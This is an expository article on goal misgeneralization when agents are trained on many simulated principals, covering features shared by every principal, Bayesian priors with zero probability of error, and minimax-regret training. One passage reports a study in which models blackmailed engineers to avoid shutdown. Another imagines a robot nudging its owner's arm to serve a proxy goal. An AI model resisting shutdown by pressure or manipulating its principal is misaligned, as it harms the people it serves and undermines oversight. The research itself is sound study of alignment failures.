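# Correlations shared by every training principal, and the limits of randomizing principals

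## Training an agent on many principals, and the claim made for it

Engineers can train a household robot in simulation before anyone buys it. They write a program that plays the owner, give each copy a different goal (the blue cup on the table, the towels in the second drawer), and have it point to show the robot that goal. The robot has no direct access to the goal. It sees only where the arm points and the objects in the room, and after it acts, it receives a reward if the right object ends up in the right place. After training with many thousands of simulated owners, the robot does well with most of them, including owners whose goals are new to it. The engineers then ship it to real people who were not part of the simulation.

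The owner in this example is the robot's *principal*, the person or program whose goal an agent should serve. The simulated owners, together with how often the robot meets each kind, form its *training population*. The *intended goal* is what the designers want the robot to pursue, which here is whatever its principal wants. To pursue it, the robot needs *intent inference*, which means using all the evidence to work out what the principal wants, while allowing that any one signal, such as a pointing gesture, may be wrong. One hope behind such training is that a large and varied population will produce intent inference by itself, because no simpler habit would satisfy so many different owners.

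This training combines meta-training and domain randomization. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts an agent's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) through trial, error and reward until the agent is good at one task. *Meta-training* does this over many tasks, so that the agent becomes good at learning a new task from what it sees within a single episode, without further changes to its weights. A network with memory can do this because its internal state retains information, such as the owner's gesture, that affects what it does next. *Domain randomization* means choosing the settings of each episode at random. If the simulator picks a new kitchen and new lighting every time, the robot can't learn to depend on a particular kitchen or lighting. Engineers can also randomize what the owners want, how long they wait before pointing, and how steadily they hold their arm.

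### Learning to read a goal

One way to meta-train goal inference starts from demonstrations. Inverse reinforcement learning takes an expert's behaviour and looks for the reward that the expert was maximizing, but a handful of demonstrations fits many different rewards. For example, someone who walks round a lawn to reach a door may dislike grass or like gravel. In *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2019) narrowed the possible rewards by learning a prior over intentions, which captures the rewards that demonstrators tended to have across many earlier tasks.

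They model an expert who takes a path τ with probability p(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z, where R(τ) is the total reward along the path and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Better paths are likelier, and bad ones remain possible. For each training task they split the demonstrations into two sets. From shared parameters θ they take a gradient step on the first set, φ = θ − α∇L(θ), where α is the step size and L is the negative log-probability of those demonstrations. They then check how probable the adapted reward φ makes the second set, and they move θ so that this check comes out better over all the tasks together. The resulting θ is a poor reward for any one task and a good place to start for all of them. (This stretches the definition of meta-training a little, since the weights of the reward network do move a few steps on each new task.)

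Xu and colleagues tested the method in simulated houses with 1,004 training tasks, which involved either going to an object or place, or picking up an object and carrying it somewhere else. They then gave it five demonstrations of a new task in a house outside the training set. An agent acting on the inferred reward succeeded at 56.3% of the carrying tasks, compared with 48.1% for a reward learned from random weights and 3.7% for a policy that imitated the demonstrated actions. Variety of tasks alone does not explain the gain, because a single reward trained on the average of all the tasks and then fine-tuned reached only 38.3%, which was worse than starting from random weights.

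This method requires knowing which demonstrations belong to the same task. *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2019) removes that requirement. In its model, a hidden variable m represents what the demonstrator is trying to do. One network infers m from a single demonstration, and another computes the reward of a state and action given m. The second network could ignore m and learn a single reward for all demonstrators, so the training objective also favours high mutual information between m and the behaviour that the reward induces. Mutual information measures how well each can be predicted from the other.

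Their most telling test distinguishes copying a demonstration from inferring the reward behind it. In the task, a point has to get around a barrier to reach a target. After one demonstration, they moved the barrier from the left side to the right, so the kind of route demonstrated no longer worked. Policies that imitated the demonstration all scored about −29. An agent trained from scratch on the inferred reward scored −9.0, not far from an expert's −5.4.

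Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019), in *Training an Interactive Helper*, used a different design that needs no recorded demonstrations. They trained two agents together, a helper and a "prime" agent that plays the principal. Both move along a strip of five cells, and objects of two classes appear at the ends. In each episode, one class is good (+1 when either agent collects it) and the other is bad (−1), and only the prime can see which is which. The agents share the reward, and each step by the prime reduces it by 0.1, so they do better when the helper does the collecting, provided that it finds out what to collect.

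The prime and the helper developed a signal that nobody had designed. If the first object is good, the prime picks it up. If the object is bad, the prime stays where it is, and the helper infers that the other class is the good one. The pair earned 9.29 per episode out of an expected maximum of 10, and the prime moved about four times. A prime that trained alone earned 5.99 and moved 29 times.

Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019), in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, applied the same scheme to a five-by-five grid with ten objects, and then had people act as the principal. Memory was essential. In one experiment, an assistant without it moved around a lot but never collected an object. The pointing robot resembles an example in this paper, in which pointing at the correct drawer may be enough for someone unloading a dishwasher, without a full demonstration.

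Ten participants each played 20 games with a trained assistant and 20 without. They averaged 4.2 with it and 3.8 alone, while the assistant and its original artificial partner scored 4.6. The shortfall came from the 12% of episodes with people in which the assistant misread the participant and collected the wrong kind of fruit throughout. Without those episodes, the average was 4.7. Woodward and colleagues attributed the errors to co-adaptation, meaning that the assistant had grown used to how one partner showed it which fruit to collect. They expected training it with a population of partners to help.

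### Proxy goals and the case for variety

An agent with a high training score may have learned a *proxy goal*, which is a goal other than the intended one that earns the same reward in training. If every simulated owner wanted the cup, "fetch the cup" would be a proxy goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses its title term for cases where, in a new setting, a model has the capabilities that the intended goal requires, but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one. A model is capable of a task if a little tuning would get it to do the task well, and its behaviour is consistent with a task if an observer can already view it as doing that task well.

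The definition does not require the model to represent a goal internally or to desire anything. It also excludes cases where the model simply breaks down. A robot that gets stuck against a wall in a new house has failed to generalize, but it is not competently pursuing the wrong thing. The problem also differs from a badly written reward, because the feedback in training was correct throughout.

In one example from Shah and colleagues, an agent collects apples for reward in a small grid while monsters chase it, and it can pick up shields for protection. They trained the agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, and then ran it for 200 steps. Once the monsters were gone, it kept gathering shields, which had never earned it any reward, and so collected fewer apples. Training on 100-step episodes, which were long enough to include stretches without monsters, removed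 this behavior.

The same cure suggests an argument about principals. If the population of owners is varied enough, any rule that suits only one kind of owner will lose reward with someone else, and training will push the agent away from it. "Always fetch the cup" fails with an owner who wants a plate, "open the left-hand drawer" fails in the next kitchen, and "bring whatever she looked at last" fails with an owner who gazes out of the window while pointing. An agent could in principle memorize a separate rule for each owner, but with thousands of owners, and new ones in every batch, a single procedure that infers the wish from the evidence looks far simpler. Goals, habits and settings change between episodes, and the only thing common to every success is that the principal got what it wanted. In its strongest form, the claim is that a policy that succeeds with everyone must therefore track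 what each principal wants, even if nobody programs the agent to think about intentions.

Keurulainen, Westerlund and colleagues (2021) report something like this on a small scale in *Learning to Assist Agents by Observing Them*. Their helper deals with four kinds of agent, each heading for its own goal in a seven-by-seven grid, and it can take a small penalty to open a shortcut through a wall. A helper that saw nothing of an agent's past still learned a crude rule for the average agent, roughly "open the wall if all the goals lie beyond it", and got a mean return of −4.82. A helper that had watched the first four steps of four earlier episodes got −4.66, and its internal representation had sorted the agents by goal, although it wasn't directly trained to do so. A helper given the true goal got −4.48, so watching closed a little under half of the gap. Keurulainen and colleagues write that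 capabilities similar to inverse reinforcement learning "arise spontaneously" from meta-learning, though four goals is a small population from which to draw that conclusion.

Other authors recommend more varied training but don't make the full claim. Shah and colleagues put more diverse training data first among their general remedies for goal misgeneralization. They also relay a proposal to use a wider range of partners for an agent that follows its demonstrator even when the demonstrator is wrong.

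Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI apply the idea to language models in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They note that as models spread into more uses, nobody can train them for every situation they will meet. They generated conversations that cross fifteen desirable traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction, with twelve domains from medicine to law, and replaced 5% of a standard reinforcement learning mixture with them. The resulting model did better than one trained with the same compute on only the standard data on 44 of 53 evaluations from outside the training distribution, with a mean gain of 9.1 percentage points. The gain was statistically significant on 30 of the 53, and results were significantly worse on 3.

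A second model, whose 5% contained only health conversations, improved on 17 of 19 evaluations. This is good evidence that desirable behaviour transfers, but it makes the effect harder to attribute to the breadth of the data. The study also varies topics and situations much more deliberately than it varies whom the model serves.

Anthropic broadened its alignment training in response to a failure. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier case study in which models from across the industry, faced with fictional dilemmas, sometimes went as far as blackmailing engineers to avoid a shutdown. Anthropic now attributes this behaviour largely to the pre-trained model and to later training that did too little to discourage it. At the time of Claude 4, the vast majority of Anthropic's alignment training was ordinary chat. The company says that a diverse set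 of environments, along with better chat data and documents in line with the model's written principles, lowered the rate of misaligned behaviour on held-out tests.

### What all the principals have in common

The objection concerns *shared features*, which are properties that every principal in the training population has. Suppose the simulated owners differ in every taste and habit, but all of them always point at the right drawer. A robot that pursues "go where the arm points" and a robot that pursues "give the owner what she wants" then behave identically with every owner and earn the same reward, so the reward gives no reason to prefer either robot. Adding more owners does not help if they also point correctly.

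Shah and colleagues give a hypothetical example of the general problem. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, an AI system learns to schedule the social life of a user, Alice, who tends to meet her friends in restaurants. "Book a restaurant" and "arrange what Alice prefers" require different actions only once the pandemic begins and she wants video calls. They add that training always contains many fixed features of this kind, and that the main difficulty with diverse data is anticipating every relevant kind of diversity before deployment.

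Four shared features bear directly on intent inference, and each of them permits its own proxy goal:

| Shared feature | Proxy goal that it permits | An owner with whom the proxy fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Competence: every principal demonstrates correctly | Copy the demonstration | Points at the wrong drawer by mistake |
| Presence: the principal is always on the scene | Serve whoever is there | Goes out and leaves a guest in the house |
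| Consistency: the principal wants the same thing throughout | Serve the first goal shown | Changes her mind halfway |
| Honesty: every principal conveys its wishes truthfully | Serve what the principal says | Asks for the television only to please a visitor |

These features appear in the experiments on goal inference. Xu and colleagues assume that the worse a path is, the less likely an expert is to take it. Yu and colleagues produced their demonstrations with experts trained on the true reward, so the demonstrator headed for the right target even in the test with the shifted barrier. Keurulainen and colleagues used agents that keep the same goal in the episodes the helper watches and in the one where the helper acts. In the experiments by Woodward and colleagues, the artificial principal makes mistakes at first because it is also learning. But throughout the episode it is on the grid with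 the assistant and seeks the same class of object, and it shares the assistant's reward, so it has no incentive to mislead.

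## Why a feature that never varies leaves two goals equally rewarded

Adding more owners does not help if all of them point correctly, as a short derivation shows. We can write a principal as a pair (g, f), where g is the goal, such as having the blue cup, and f is everything else about the principal that could matter, including voice, speed and error rate. The principal sends a signal s, which for the household robot is the direction of the owner's arm. The robot observes s and some other evidence, but never g itself.

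A policy is a rule that turns what an agent has observed into what it does next. Policy I (for intent) works out g from all the evidence, including s, and serves g. Policy P (for proxy) always follows s.

Suppose that every training principal has the same features, f = f₀, and that s is right whenever f = f₀. With a principal who wants g, policy P goes where the arm points, finds the right object there and earns the full reward V(g). Policy I can do no better than V(g), and at its best it earns exactly that. If p(g) is the share of principals who want g, each policy has the expected reward

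Σ p(g) V(g),

summed over all goals. The two policies earn the same with each goal separately, before any averaging, so they earn the same for every distribution p. Engineers can go from four goals to four million, or make the rare ones common, and the difference stays at zero.

If a share α of the training principals have a different f, and policy P earns on average L less than policy I with them, then policy I's average reward across all principals is higher by αL, because the two policies earn the same with the rest. This difference is the agent's only reward incentive to infer intent.

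When α = 0, zero is a generous figure for policy I, because an agent that allows for mistakes will sometimes overrule an owner who pointed correctly but wanted something unusual. With faultless owners, every such intervention loses reward, so policy P earns more. Policy I matches it only once it has learned never to overrule the owner's pointing, which is correct for this population.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines the same condition for training environments, which it calls levels. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. In one example, a mouse looks for cheese in a maze, and the cheese is usually in the top-left corner. When it is there, "go to the corner" and "go to the cheese" require the same path, so training in that maze cannot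 correct a mouse that takes the best path to the corner. Only a maze with the cheese elsewhere can correct it. By analogy, a *distinguishing principal* is one with whom the proxy goal and the intended goal require different behaviour, and α is the share of such principals in the training population.

### A thousand owners who point correctly

In an illustrative example, a robot fetches one of four objects for each of 1,000 principals, scoring 1 for the right object and 0 for a wrong one. The principals differ in goal, voice and speed, but they all point at the object they want. A policy that fetches the object the principal wants and one that fetches the object the principal points at therefore both score 1.00.

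Now suppose ten of the 1,000 point at the wrong object while saying what they want the right one for. One of them points at a towel and says she would like to drink her tea. Policy I combines the remark with the gesture, brings the cup and still scores 1.00. Policy P brings ten wrong objects and scores 0.99, so the gap is αL with α = 0.01 and L = 1. In new homes where 30% of owners make the same kind of mistake and also say what they want the object for, policy I still scores 1.00, while policy P falls to 0.70. Policy P would have fallen just as far if training had contained no pointing mistakes, but the problem would not have shown up in its training score.

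To create a gap, variation among owners has to break the match between the signal and the wish. Making the owners' arms tremble doesn't do this. It changes f, and the robot may learn something useful from it, such as averaging the direction over a second or two, but a trembling hand still points at the right object. Policy P loses nothing, so L = 0 and the gap is zero even if every owner in the population trembles.

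It can also break that match in a way that teaches a new rule. Suppose the ten owners who err all wear a trainee's badge, and nobody else does. The rule "obey anyone not marked as a trainee, and listen to what trainees say" then earns full reward in training, but fails as soon as experienced people make mistakes.

| Policy | Training: all point correctly | Training: 10 badged trainees err | Deployment: 30% err, no badges |
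| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I: infer the wish from all the evidence | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| P: go where the arm points | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Obey anyone without a badge | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 |

Some marks are harder to spot than a badge. In the version without badges, if the 990 competent owners point in silence, then only the people who err say what the object is for, and the rule "ignore the arm whenever the owner talks" also scores 1.00. A robot that followed this rule would do badly with an owner who points correctly while chatting about the weather. To rule out such shortcuts, the engineers have to make sure that nothing the robot can observe, apart from the evidence about the wish itself, predicts who is about to be wrong.

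### Inference with a zero in it

There is a theoretical reason to expect inference from agents that have trained on many tasks, and it also predicts how the inference will go wrong. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, analyse a training loop with a hidden parameter θ. Each round resets the network's memory, draws θ at random from a distribution P(θ), generates a sequence from it and has the network predict the sequence item by item. The loop then adjusts the weights to reduce the prediction error. The network never sees θ. Given the items so far, written x₍<t₎, the next item looks on average like a draw from

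P(xₜ | x₍<t₎) = Σ P(θ | x₍<t₎) P(xₜ | θ, x₍<t₎),

summed over θ. This is the Bayesian prediction: it combines what each hypothesis predicts, weighted by how probable that hypothesis is after the evidence. A network that minimizes its error approximates this formula without ever applying Bayes' rule explicitly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes such inference as "amortized", because training pays the cost of learning the rule once and the network reuses it afterwards.

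Coin tosses are a simple case. If all biases are equally likely beforehand, the Bayesian probability of heads after h heads in n tosses is (h + 1)/(n + 2), so an ideal predictor only has to keep two counts. Ortega and colleagues trained a small network on such coins and found that its memory states closely resembled a grid of those counts.

In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested the theory more widely, on ten prediction tasks and four tasks of choosing repeatedly between two slot machines, all simple enough that the optimal behaviour is known. After training, the networks behaved almost indistinguishably from the Bayes-optimal agents. Their internal states also largely matched. The researchers could map a network's state to a state of the optimal agent that gave nearly the same output. Mapping from the optimal agent's state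 to the network's was less reliable, probably because a network may distinguish histories, such as heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads, that the optimal agent treats as the same. Mikulik and colleagues caution that in more complex tasks training may not reach the optimum, or the network may be unable to represent it.

For a robot with many owners, θ is the principal and P(θ) is the training population. The frequencies in that population become the robot's prior probabilities, so if no owner in training ever pointed wrongly, the prior probability of a mistake is zero.

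To see the effect, take an owner who points at the drawer of spare fuses during breakfast. She may want a fuse, or she may want something for breakfast and have pointed wrongly. Say that owners want a fuse at one breakfast in 1,000, and always point at that drawer when they do. Say also that owners err 1% of the time, and that one error in ten lands on the fuse drawer. (These numbers are illustrative too.) Then

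- mistake: 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001
- odd goal: 0.001 × 1 = 0.001

The two explanations are about equally likely, so a robot that can ask should ask. Now suppose she adds that it is for her coffee, and that half of the people who want something for breakfast say this, but only one in 1,000 of those who want a fuse. The mistake then has a weight of 0.0005 and the odd goal 0.000001, so a mistake is 500 times as likely.

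If the error rate is zero, the mistake has a weight of 0 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0. The odd goal is then certain, however little sense it makes, and later remarks can't change this because they only multiply the zero. The robot therefore brings the fuse, as policy P would, having weighed all the evidence correctly by the standards of its training population.

Two recent papers describe this limit in general terms. According to *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026), the predictions of its Bayesian framework extend to deployment insofar as the new environment lies in the support of the training distribution, meaning that training gave it some probability. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) study when a prompt can make an ideal pretrained predictor optimal for a new task. If the task had zero probability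 in training and requires behaviour unlike anything in the training mixture, a prompt may not be enough, and engineers may have to change the weights. For the robot, this would mean that nothing the owner says during breakfast could introduce the idea that she made a mistake. Genewein and colleagues add that for the largest models it is hard to say which tasks are new in this sense.

A feature that never varies is the extreme case of a gradual effect. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) gives a bound on how fast a model identifies a new task from examples. Identification is slower the further the task lies from the bulk of the prior, and faster when the training distribution has heavier tails, which make unusual tasks less rare. A robot that has met very few mistakes can still recognize one, but it needs more evidence.

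But real networks do not always follow the Bayesian formula. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to continue a series of input-output pairs. A hidden vector of eight numbers determined the outputs, and each training set contained a fixed number of vectors. With up to about 64 vectors, the networks behaved as if no others existed, as the theory predicts. With more, they began to solve problems with vectors that had zero probability in training. With the largest numbers of vectors, their predictions came close to those of ridge regression, a standard method that works for any vector.

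So a zero in the training population need not remain a zero in the trained network, and here variety removed it. But the new vectors in this experiment differ from the old ones only in their numbers. An owner who points wrongly differs in how the signal relates to the wish, which was the same for every training owner.

### A wrong goal or a false belief

A robot that always goes where its owner's arm points might have the wrong goal, which is to go where the arm points. It might instead have the right goal, to give the owner what she wants, but also a fixed false belief that people never point wrongly. An owner who points at the wrong thing won't notice any difference, but her engineers should care because the two problems need different remedies. A robot whose goal is to give her what she wants has a reason to use the information that people make mistakes, while one whose goal is to go where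 the arm points has none.

The definition of goal misgeneralization from Shah and colleagues covers both cases, because it ascribes goals on the basis of behaviour.

The obvious experiment, making the arm conflict with the owner's words, can't show which goal the robot has, for the reason just given. If the robot assigns mistakes a probability of exactly zero, it brings the fuse even if its only aim is to please her. Shah and colleagues report a real case with the same ambiguity, in which an agent kept following a partner that led it astray even though it could observe its penalties growing. A belief open to revision should have changed, but a fixed belief and a wrong goal both fit what the agent did.

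A better test removes the signal by having an owner with both hands full say that she would like a drink. A robot whose goal is to follow her arm's direction has no direction to follow, whereas one whose goal is to serve her can act on the remark. The test works only if the robot learned to use such remarks in training, since otherwise the robot may fail because it lacks the skill.

Engineers could also let the robot influence where the person points. A robot with the wrong goal could then shorten its trip by nudging her elbow so that she points at the nearest object. A robot with the right goal would gain nothing from this, provided it has learned that she points because of what she wants and that moving her arm doesn't change what she wants.

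The engineers might also learn something by lightly retraining the robot to correct a few mistakes in one kitchen and seeing how far the change spreads. If a single belief about pointing was at fault, correcting it should affect how the robot treats other owners in other rooms. A change confined to that kitchen would look more like an exception added to the old goal. This evidence is weaker, because the effects of fine-tuning can spread or fail to spread for many other reasons.

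The question may also have no answer for a particular robot. Ortega and colleagues describe a trained network's memory as a summary of the past, in which two histories can share one state if they lead to the same predictions. With faultless owners, "she pointed at the cup" and "she wants the cup" are true on exactly the same occasions, so one internal state can stand for both. Training doesn't force a network to merge them, and some networks may keep them apart. But a network that has merged them has no separate belief about the owner's wish for engineers to correct. If they search its activations for that wish, they will find the same state that represents where she is pointing.

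### When reward cannot choose

If both policies earn the same reward, something else must determine which one the agent learns. Shah and colleagues point to inductive bias, a learning system's tendency to favor some solutions over others that fit the data equally well, and to chance, such as the random initial weights. Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately leave inductive bias out. Their theorems about rare distinguishing cases establish when misgeneralization is possible, but not how likely it is.

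One common proposal is that neural networks favour simple solutions. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turned this into a formula for the choice between memorizing the training tasks and learning a general method. With simplified notation, and applied here to policies I and P, it would read

log odds of I over P = c · Nᵏ · ΔL − ΔK.

N is the amount of training, c is a positive constant, and k is between 0 and 1. ΔL is how much better policy I does on the training data, and ΔK is how much more complex it is. Wurgaft and colleagues estimated complexity by compressing each method's code and data into the smallest file they could. After fitting three constants, they predicted their transformers' outputs with a mean R² of 0.97 on linear regression, where 1 would be perfect. They only compared memorizing with generalizing, so applying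 the formula to principals is an extrapolation.

If it does apply, ΔL is zero when all principals share the feature of pointing correctly. The first term is then zero for every N, so the choice depends entirely on complexity, however long training runs. If policy I has even a small advantage, the first term grows with training and can eventually outweigh a fixed difference in complexity.

For a robot that learns from scratch, a preference for simplicity probably favours policy P over policy I. Policy P is a single, short procedure that works for every training owner: read the owner's arm and go where it points. Policy I must also read the arm, and it needs a model of what people want at breakfast, an estimate of how often they err, and a way to weigh one against the other. These additions earn no extra reward when owners never err. Inference is surely simpler than a separate rule for each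 of thousands of owners, but policy P doesn't need separate rules either.

The answer may be different for an agent built on a language model. People often misspeak and correct themselves in the text these models learn from, so the agent may be able to recognize a mistake before it trains with its first simulated owner. Policy I would then add little complexity, though the reward would not encourage the agent to use that ability.

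*When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (Goddard, Smith and colleagues, 2025) shows how a preference for simple solutions can help a model trained on varied tasks generalize beyond them. Its tasks resemble those of Raventós and colleagues, but every hidden vector has length one and lies within a certain angle of a fixed direction. A Bayesian estimator with this training distribution as its prior can never give an answer outside that range. Transformers trained on ranges narrower than about 120° did well only inside them. Those trained on wider ranges did well in all directions, including the opposite one, where they had never trained.

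More surprisingly, transformers trained on ranges of 45° or more also handled vectors shorter than one. The training vectors all had the same length, but varying their direction was enough for the networks to cope when the length changed. This is probably because ordinary regression doesn't use the length, so a network would need an extra mechanism to exploit it. With pointing, however, relying on the arm is simpler, and treating it as unreliable takes the extra mechanism.

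Chance can matter as much as simplicity in determining which goal an agent learns. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained over 1,000 agents in small mazes. In one experiment the goal was always a yellow line, so colour and shape coincided throughout training. They then offered 100 of these agents a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. Most chose the gem, which suggests they had learned the colour. But when the line was green instead of red, many chose the line and others still chose the gem, though their training had differed only in the random seed.

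A screen makes yellow from red and green light, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose that each agent had come to detect the goal mainly through one of these channels. Whether an agent seemed to care about colour or shape depended on which channel it happened to use. Dorn, Alex and Krueger likewise found in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning* that agents in a simple environment generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, often for no reason the researchers could identify.

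In the maze, "colour" and "shape" were the experimenters' categories, and the agents had not learned exactly either one. Similarly, a robot might learn neither policy I nor policy P exactly. If it trained on faultless owners, for example, it could learn to fetch whatever lies closest to the owner's fingertip. That rule picks the right object in every training kitchen but fails when somebody points across the room.

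## How many distinguishing principals are enough, and what is left when there are none

When a share α of principals are distinguishing, inferring intent raises average reward by αL. A perfect learner would respond to any positive difference in reward, but real training is imperfect and can miss a small one. The best evidence that variety works, and of how large α has to be, comes from video games and mazes, where researchers can move one object and see which goal an agent has learned.

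### Coins and shields

In CoinRun, a two-dimensional video game, the player starts at the left end of a level and dodges monsters and crates to reach a coin, which in the standard game is always at the far right. Langosco, Koch and colleagues showed in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that an agent trained on these levels learns to reach the end of the level and ignores the coin. When they put the coin somewhere else in 2% of the training levels, the failure went away.

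Shah and colleagues reran the experiment. Their agent, trained with the coin at the end, earned almost the same reward when the coin was invisible, so it probably collected coins elsewhere by running into them on its way to the wall. They then trained agents with the coin placed at random within the last 20% of the level. These agents collected coins anywhere in the level, including places where no training coin had been.

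That variation was narrow but common. The coin was 80%, 90% or 100% of the way through the level, and in about two-thirds of training levels it was short of the end.

Shah and colleagues corrected their shield-gathering agents just by lengthening the training episodes. Agents trained on 100-step episodes instead of 25-step ones behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step episodes, and once the monsters had gone they picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random. The short episodes also provided the necessary information, since shields never earned a reward. But they included too few situations in which pursuing shields for their own sake reduced the agents' reward.

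Longer episodes helped here because something new could happen in them. With simulated owners, they would help if, for example, the simulator let an owner get tired and point carelessly. An owner programmed to always point at the right drawer will still do so after a thousand steps.

These results date from 2022, and the agents were small networks trained from scratch. The results show that adding variety can remove a proxy goal, but not how rare the distinguishing cases can be before this stops working.

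### Average reward and worst-case regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied that question in theory and then in mazes. They call a level distinguishing by a margin C if some policy that is perfect for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best possible true reward. Not every such policy has to fall short, because a mouse heading for the corner may happen to pass the cheese. A share α of the training levels and a larger share β of the deployment levels are distinguishing. The worrying case is when α is near zero and β is near one.

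Standard training maximizes average reward over a fixed mix of levels. Suppose that it ends with a policy within ε of the best possible average, on a scale where rewards run from 0 to 1. By their Theorem 1, if α ≤ ε, the policies that qualify include one that pursues the proxy goal perfectly in deployment and falls more than βC short of the best true reward there. The proof has three steps:

1. In a non-distinguishing level, a policy that is perfect for the proxy goal loses nothing.
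2. In a distinguishing level it can lose at most 1. These levels have a share α, so its average loss in training is at most α, which is no more than ε.
3. In deployment it loses more than C in a share β of the levels, and therefore more than βC on average.

None of the experiments by Abdel Sadek and colleagues includes a principal. Applying the theorem to owners goes beyond their paper, because it means treating the owner as part of the level, with her goal, voice and error rate among the settings. Their policies observe the whole level, whereas a robot never observes what its owner wants. This difference doesn't matter for Theorem 1, because a policy that goes where the arm points only has to see the arm.

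For example, training that stops at any policy within 0.01 of perfect may stop at the pointing policy, which scored 0.99 when ten in 1,000 owners erred.

When α is zero, the condition α ≤ ε holds for every ε, including zero, so even perfect optimization permits the proxy goal. More computing power or a better algorithm can reduce ε, which helps when distinguishing principals are rare but not when there are none.

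A different objective, minimax regret, handles rare cases much better. The *regret* of a policy in a level is the best reward any policy could get there minus the reward this policy gets. Minimax regret training minimizes a policy's expected regret on the worst possible mix of levels. By Theorem 2, a policy within ε of that minimum is also within ε of the best possible true reward in deployment, whatever the mix of levels, as long as every deployment level belongs to the space used in training.

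When the policy can see which level it is in, the reason is that some policy acts optimally in every level, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of zero can then lose at most ε in any level. Failing only rarely does not lower a proxy goal's worst-case regret. The pointing policy loses 0.01 on average in training, but its worst-case regret is 1 because it fails completely with an owner who errs.

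This guarantee is weaker for principals because their wishes are hidden. Suppose two owners both point silently at the fuse drawer during breakfast. One wants a fuse, and the other wants a cup and has pointed at the wrong drawer. If the robot cannot ask, the best it can do is toss a coin between the fuse and the cup, because any policy has a regret of at least ½ with one of the owners. A third owner then points at the fuse drawer and says it is for her coffee. A robot that ignores her remark and tosses the coin again still has a worst-case regret of ½, so the objective does not reward using the remark.

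Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a looser bound for such cases. It is ε plus the difference between the unavoidable regret in the worst mix and in deployment. They suggest that a refinement by Beukman and colleagues (2024), which ranks policies that tie on the worst case, could address the problem. The plain pointing policy is still excluded in this example because its regret with the second owner is 1.

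Training against the levels where the agent earns least can favor levels that no agent could solve. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried it, the training algorithm accumulated mazes in which walls cut the mouse off from the cheese. About 80% of its stored levels were unsolvable for most training mixes, and the agents did not even learn to solve ordinary mazes. A similar search among simulated owners would presumably select people who want something that isn't in the house. Selecting for high regret avoids this because regret measures how much better the agent could have done, and no agent could have done better with those owners.

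### The share at which each method failed

In the experiments, a mouse moved around a 13-by-13 grid. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied α from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and then tested each agent on 256 mazes, most of them distinguishing. They compared three training methods:

- Domain randomization draws each batch of mazes from the fixed mix.
- Prioritized level replay samples from the same mix, but stores the mazes with the highest regret and trains the agent on those.
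- ACCEL, short for "adversarially compounding complexity by editing levels", also makes altered copies of the stored mazes.

The second and third methods require a value for the regret in each maze. In one version, a graph algorithm calculated the best possible reward exactly. The more realistic version instead used the highest reward the agent had obtained in that maze.

| Usual training maze | Proxy goal | Domain randomization | Regret-based methods |
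| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheese in the top-left corner | Go to the corner | Fails until α is around 10% | All succeed at 1%, and some at lower shares |
| Cheese on a dish | Go to the dish | Succeeds from about 1% | Succeed at some shares where domain randomization fails |
| Three keys, ten chests | Collect keys, even more than the chests require | Fails until α is around 10% | ACCEL does worse than domain randomization when it estimates regret from experience |

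ACCEL with exact regret did well in all three kinds of maze at every positive share of distinguishing mazes tested, including one in 100,000. Each of the weaker regret-based methods failed below a certain share.

The problem in keys and chests was estimating regret. The distinguishing mazes had ten keys and only three chests, so the agent rarely did well by luck, and the algorithm had no record of how much better it could have done. Simulated owners could cause the same problem. If the robot never happens to satisfy an owner who points wrongly, a method that relies on past rewards may treat her as impossible to please and stop selecting her.

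The thresholds also depend on how prominent the proxy is. In the main experiments, the dish took up six channels of the mouse's input and the cheese only one. When each had a single channel, even domain randomization was fairly robust at small shares, but adding channels for the dish made it much more prone to fail. For a household robot, the owner's arm may be far easier to read than the meaning of her remarks, which would raise the required share. So the mouse experiments don't give a universal percentage that can be applied to people.

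When the share α of distinguishing principals is small, a sample can also miss them all by chance. At α = 0.01, the probability that 300 episodes contain no distinguishing principal is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Engineers need roughly 3/α episodes for a 95% chance of including at least one. This matters most when real people take part, since every episode takes somebody's time. It also matters in testing, because a robot can pass 300 trials without meeting an owner who would have exposed it.

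But meeting them is not enough. Training on the cheese mazes ran for 200 million steps, in batches of 256 parallel mazes with 128 steps each. If every batch used new mazes, as the description of the method implies, training used about 1.56 million mazes. At α = 1%, about 15,600 of them came from the generator that puts the cheese anywhere, yet domain randomization still produced mice that favoured the corner.

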